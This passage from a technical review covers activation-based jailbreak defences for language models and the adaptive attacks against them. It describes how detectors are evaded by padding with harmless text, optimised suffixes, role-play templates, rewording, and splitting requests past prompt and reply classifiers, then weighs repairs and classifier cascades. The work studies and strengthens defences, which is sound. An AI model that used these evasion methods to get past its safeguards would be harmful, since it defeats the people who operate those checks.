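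AlphaSteer can miss more prompts than the blind-spot argument implies. Its correction is $\lambda(w^{\top}Ph)\,r$, where $Ph$ is the part of the activation $h$ that is close to zero for harmless prompts. A prompt gets no correction if $Ph$ is at right angles to $w$, even if $Ph$ is large and the prompt is therefore well outside the benign region.

Chen and colleagues found gaps in AlphaSteer without any adaptive attack. They fitted it on Mistral-7B using adversarial suffixes as the only jailbreaks, then tested it on five other kinds. The average StrongREJECT score on those five was 32%, compared with 59% for the undefended model and about 5% when they fitted AlphaSteer on all six kinds. These scores show that AlphaSteer depends heavily on the jailbreaks used to fit it. They don't confirm the blind-spot argument, because the unfamiliar jailbreaks may have looked benign or may have got a correction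 that was too weak.

The attack on SaP, whose gate closely matches the one in the argument, is better evidence that such prompts exist, at least for this detector. The attacker used suffixes that kept activations inside SaP's safe region at the layer it reads. SaP detected none of them, and 62% still produced harmful answers on Llama 2 and 92% on Vicuna.

Those attacks are possible because the gate reads only part of what the model uses. If the activations of *every* token at one layer exactly matched those of a harmless prompt, the remaining layers would do the same computation and the model would predict the same next token for both prompts. When a gate reads only the last token, the other tokens can still carry the harmful request. A reference that covers a region instead of a single point gives the attacker even more freedom.

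Prefilling may not be as general an example as Mitra thought. Hu and colleagues found that a linear probe caught 68% to 97% of prefilling attacks on three models, and SALO caught about 99%. Prefilling also requires an attacker who can write part of the model's reply, not just the prompt.

### Developers' tests and rivals' tests

Adaptive attacks in the first table succeeded much less often when developers tested their own defences (at most 17% of the time) than when rivals tested them (31% to 92%).

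JBShield is the only defence in the table with adaptive attack results from both its developers and outside researchers. According to Derya and Sunar, the developers also attacked the toxic score and reported a 0% success rate. Both teams targeted the same weakness, so Derya and Sunar's later success probably came from a better search. They couldn't check this because the developers hadn't published the details or code of their attack.

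Testers can put in different amounts of effort even within one paper. Derya and Sunar tested JBShield with three kinds of attack, several choices of layer and five recalibrations. They tested RTV, their own detector, with two attacks, the first of which they had tuned on 20 prompts. RTV may well be the stronger detector, but its test was easier.

Some of the gap would appear even if everyone tested equally hard. Developers are unlikely to publish a defence that fails their own adaptive test, and rivals have little reason to write about an attack that didn't work. The rivals also had an interest in the result, since each was proposing a replacement. Every test in the table comes from a team with its own defence to promote.

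The attack success rate in a developer's test can also understate how much protection a defence has lost. Bosco and Srinivasan report an adaptive attack success rate of 15.3% for their gate on Mistral, about the same as the steering field's 15.5%. But their gate started from a much lower undefended rate and lost most of its protection, while the steering field lost only about 15% of its protection.

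## Repairing the part that failed

Adaptive attacks on gated defences have mostly succeeded by evading the detector, and most repairs with published results also change the detector. A builder still needs to find out which part failed before choosing a repair. On Mistral-7B, for example, a better detector would stop most of the suffixes optimised through the steering, but it would not help against role-play prompts, which the detector already catches.

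| Diagnosis | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Added text dilutes the detector's score | Give more weight to the most harmful-looking tokens | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
| The detector fires on jailbreak templates | Train it on harmless requests in the same templates | Collecting examples of the templates |
| A template or rewording hides the harm | Add a detector of a different kind | More computing |
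| Steering fails after detection | Recalibrate it, or send a fixed refusal | Blunt replies to false alarms |
| Either part may fail | Check the reply, or add an always-on layer | More computing, or more refusals |

### Added text that dilutes the score

An attacker can easily dilute the signal of a detector that averages over every token in the prompt. Bosco and Srinivasan appended harmless sentences to harmful requests on Falcon-Mamba. With two sentences, attack success was 2.5%. With four, the detector's firing rate fell to 81% and attack success rose to 19.0%. With eight, the detector fired on 6% of prompts and attack success reached 90.0%. This attack requires no access to the model and no optimisation.

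They also ran a white-box version, searching for a suffix that lowered the detector's average score as far as possible. When they appended it to new requests, the firing rate fell from 100% to zero and attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%, the same rate as with no defence.

Their repair replaces the average with a harm-weighted pool. If $s_t$ is the probe's score for token $t$, then

$$s_{\text{pool}} = \sum_t w_t\,s_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\tau s_t}}{\sum_u e^{\tau s_u}}.$$

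Tokens with high harm scores get most of the weight. The constant $\tau$ sets how much extra weight they get. The pooled score is the plain average when $\tau$ is zero and approaches the highest single score as $\tau$ grows.

Suppose a request has five tokens that score −1, 2, 8, 5 and 1, the detector fires above 0, and $\tau = 1$. The token that scores 8 gets about 95% of the weight, and the one that scores 5 gets most of the rest. The attacker then appends five padding tokens that score −6 each.

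| | Plain average | Harm-weighted pool | Highest score | Highest average of three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3.0 | 7.8 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Request with padding | −1.5 | 7.8 | 8 | 5.0 |

The padding pushes the plain average below the threshold but leaves the other three scores unchanged.

The real detector behaved the same way. The evasive suffix cut the median average score from 7.8 to −7.7, while the median harm-weighted score stayed at about 46, against a threshold of about 6. The repaired detector fired on every attacked prompt, and still did so when Bosco and Srinivasan spent 200 rounds optimising a suffix against the new pool.

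That second test adds little evidence, because a suffix had almost no chance of succeeding. It can't change the activations of the tokens before it, and in a prompt of $N$ tokens the pooled score is at most $\ln(N)/\tau$ below the highest token score. With $\tau = 1$ and 1,000 tokens, that is about 7 points, but the attacked prompts cleared the threshold by about 40. The test leaves out attackers who rewrite the request and those who optimise text placed before the request, which can change the activations of everything that follows.

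Lowering the threshold is an even simpler repair, but it may make the detector fire on harmless text. Bosco and Srinivasan set the threshold so that the plain average flagged 1% of harmless prompts, which lowered it to about −18. The detector then caught the evasive suffix and still fired with 256 harmless sentences appended. They explain that the score of a heavily padded prompt approaches the average score of the padding, which is near zero. If so, the padding alone would also score far above −18 and set off the detector, and the 1% figure would hold only for harmless prompts like those in the calibration sample. Running the detector on the padding without the harmful request would show whether this happens.

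These tests used Falcon-Mamba, but the harm-weighted pool might help more on Mistral-7B, where suffixes optimised through the steering evaded the detector. Those suffixes can't have changed the activations of the request, so a detector that scored each token separately would still give the request's tokens their original scores. Whether it could catch these attacks without flagging many harmless prompts is an open question.

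### What pooling costs on long prompts

Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer, because every extra token is another chance of a high score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* measures this effect with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google's researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmless padded prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

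They compared four ways of combining token scores. The first probe takes the plain average. The second, an attention probe, learns which tokens to weight, separately from how harmful each token looks. The third, MultiMax, has several scoring heads and adds up the highest score from each. The fourth takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, much like the last column of the worked example.

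| Probe | Long harmful prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten requests missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 7.8% |
| Highest window | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |

MultiMax nearly eliminated missed attacks on long prompts, but it wrongly flagged about 8% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% of short ones. A builder who tested only short prompts would not have seen the problem. On long prompts, the window probe missed slightly more attacks than MultiMax but gave far fewer false alarms, probably because a single stray token is less likely to set it off. Google's researchers chose the window probe for their further experiments.

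An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked. It missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, but training it cost 22 times as much.

None of these changes did much for rewritten requests. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, turned each harmful request into a narrative, and an automated judge checked that the reply was still harmful. The best of the four probes missed 42.5% of these requests, compared with 47.6% for the plain average. Pooling corrects for added text that dilutes the signal, but it can't recover a signal that rewording has removed. According to the paper, its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

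### Templates that trigger or fool the detector

A detector can also learn to recognise the jailbreak template instead of the request inside it. When Bosco and Srinivasan trained a detector only on plain prompts, it fired on 78% of harmless questions placed in a jailbreak template. Adding such questions to the training data cut this rate to zero on Falcon-Mamba, and the detector still fired on every harmful request, with or without the template.

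This repair reduces over-refusal but not attack success, because both versions of the detector already caught the wrapped harmful requests. Collecting the templates takes the most work. A builder should hold some of them out of training for testing, since a detector might learn to ignore the templates it has seen and still react to new ones. The training data also needs harmful requests in the same templates, or the detector could learn to treat any prompt in a template as safe.

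Extra training data doesn't always fix the detector. In Zamba2-7B, the gate can act at the attention output or at the output of the state-space layers. At both sites, a detector trained on plain prompts fired on every wrapped harmless question. Retraining fixed this at the attention output, but the detector at the state-space output still fired on all of them. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the state-space site has no usable detector. A builder loses little by using the attention output instead, because steering works well there.

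RWKV-6 has the opposite problem, because its detector misses every harmful request placed in a well-known role-play template. The detector's average score fell from 1.000 on the plain requests to 0.011 with the template. Bosco and Srinivasan then tried a detector trained on Llama-3.1-8B, applying it through a rotation that aligns the two models' activations on shared prompts. That detector's average score fell from 0.994 to zero. They infer that the template changes how the model represents the request, rather than only exploiting a weakness in one detector.

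The second detector is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may have been nearly identical to the first. It read the same RWKV-6 activations, and the same kind of rotation had reproduced RWKV-6's own refusal direction almost exactly. Training on harmful requests in this template is an obvious first repair, but it might not work for the next template.

A more general option is a detector with different weaknesses, such as a language model that reads the text of the prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified Google's rewritten requests, it missed 20.7%, about half as many as the window probe. It also flagged 14.1% of the harmless short questions about security, compared with 6.7% for the probe, so part of its advantage may come from being stricter.

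*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a reason to combine probes with text classifiers. On about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to jailbreak Anthropic's models, the errors of a probe and a separate text classifier overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. A weighted average of the probe's and the text classifier's scores stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used to measure the result, which could exaggerate the gain, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

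### Steering that fails after detection

If the detector fires but steering fails, the builder should first recalibrate the steering strength using replies of the length users will receive. If no strength both stops attacks and keeps those replies coherent, as was the case with Falcon-Mamba, a fixed refusal is the better repair.

A builder who wants to keep steering can use a second direction to counter a specific attack. For role-play, Bosco and Srinivasan estimated the direction that the template adds to a harmful prompt, then removed it while adding the refusal direction. The table shows attack success.

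| Model | Neither direction | Refusal direction only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 81.5% | 38.0% | 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B, separate run | 86.0% | – | 51.0% |
| RWKV-6, without the gate | 19.0% | 8.0% | 57.0% |
| Zamba2-7B, state-space output | 0.0% | 5.0% | 8.3% |

The repair helped on the first two models and made the other two less safe. On RWKV-6, removing the role-play direction caused the drop in safety. On Zamba2, the undefended model had resisted every attack, so there was nothing to repair. Even on Falcon-Mamba, a fixed refusal would reduce the remaining 17.5% to zero on the same detected requests. The second direction also depends on the template used to estimate it, so another attack may need another direction.

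### Checking the reply as well

A check on the reply can stop a harmful answer when the detector has missed the prompt or steering has failed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* are the best-documented deployed example. They began as two models, one given only the prompt to screen and the other only the reply.

Checking the prompt and the reply separately left the defence open to some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attackers who scattered a harmful request through harmless material and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the reply looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. Anthropic fixed this with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then reads the reply alongside the prompt as the model writes it.

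Evading a classifier in this way can also make the answer less useful. One attack of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The loss varied a lot between the two, so a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. Anthropic's researchers reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap first stage reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the second is a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. If $z$ is each part's score before conversion to a probability, an exchange that reaches the second stage gets

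$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

A probe that scores a reply token by token risks the same stray alarms as MultiMax. Anthropic's researchers averaged the score over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, and used a running average in deployment. They also changed the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/T}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u/T}}.$$

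Here $y$ is the label for the whole exchange, $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, and $T$ controls how far the weight concentrates on high scores. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and these weights let the probe score the opening low without penalty. In a harmless exchange, any high score gets a large weight, so training penalizes false alarms heavily. Each change lowered attack success in the tests, and using both lowered it most.

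The table compares the four versions. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, first row = 100 | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
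| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses much less computation because a probe replaced the earlier cascade's first classifier, which read all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the computation. The probe adds almost none, and it sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The final system refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, which is slightly more than the earlier cascade refused. Anthropic's researchers measured this in a month-long shadow deployment, which ran the system on real traffic to record what it would refuse. Some of those requests may have deserved a refusal.

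The gain in robustness is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, but the red-teamers found one. If the two systems were equally robust and the attempts independent, a result at least this good would occur about one time in seven. The questions and the rewards for finding jailbreaks also changed between some of the tests.

This was also human red-teaming, not a white-box test. The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that produced detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A white-box attacker would probably concentrate on the probe, because the second classifier only receives exchanges that the probe flags. Anthropic's loose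 threshold for the probe makes this harder, since the probe flags about 110 times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses. The attacker would also have to keep the probe's score low throughout the harmful reply.

The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* applies two thresholds to a probe's score. A very low or very high score settles the case, and anything in between goes to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This lowered the error rate below Flash's at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty is wide. The cascade checks only the prompt, so it can't catch a harmful reply to a request that looked harmless.

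An always-on layer can also cover the detector's misses. It could be a defence trained into the weights, such as circuit breakers or latent adversarial training, or steering weak enough to have little effect on harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B is a promising candidate for weak steering, but a builder would first need to measure how many harmless questions it refuses with steering on.

### Checklist for accepting a repair

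1. **Run a new adaptive attack on the repaired system.** Freeze the new detector, thresholds and intervention first. Replaying the old attack shows only that the old prompts no longer work.

2. **Allow edits that the repair doesn't already rule out.** For a pooled detector, that means optimised text before the request and rewording of the request itself, as well as suffixes.

3. **Report attack success and the cost to harmless users at the same threshold.** The two figures describe a usable defence only if one setting produces both.

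4. **Measure that cost on the traffic the system will receive.** Include long documents, difficult harmless questions and harmless requests in jailbreak templates. Count refusals and broken replies as well as false alarms.

5. **Test the other part again.** A better detector sends more attacks to the intervention, which may fail to stop them or even backfire.

6. **Use full-length replies.** Repeat the coherence screen and the harm judgement at the length users will receive, even if the repair changed only the detector.

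7. **State how hard the attacker tried.** For their best attack on RTV, Derya and Sunar report a 13-fold increase in computing as well as the 7% success rate. The cost matters, because a repair that only makes an attack more expensive may fail against someone with a larger budget.
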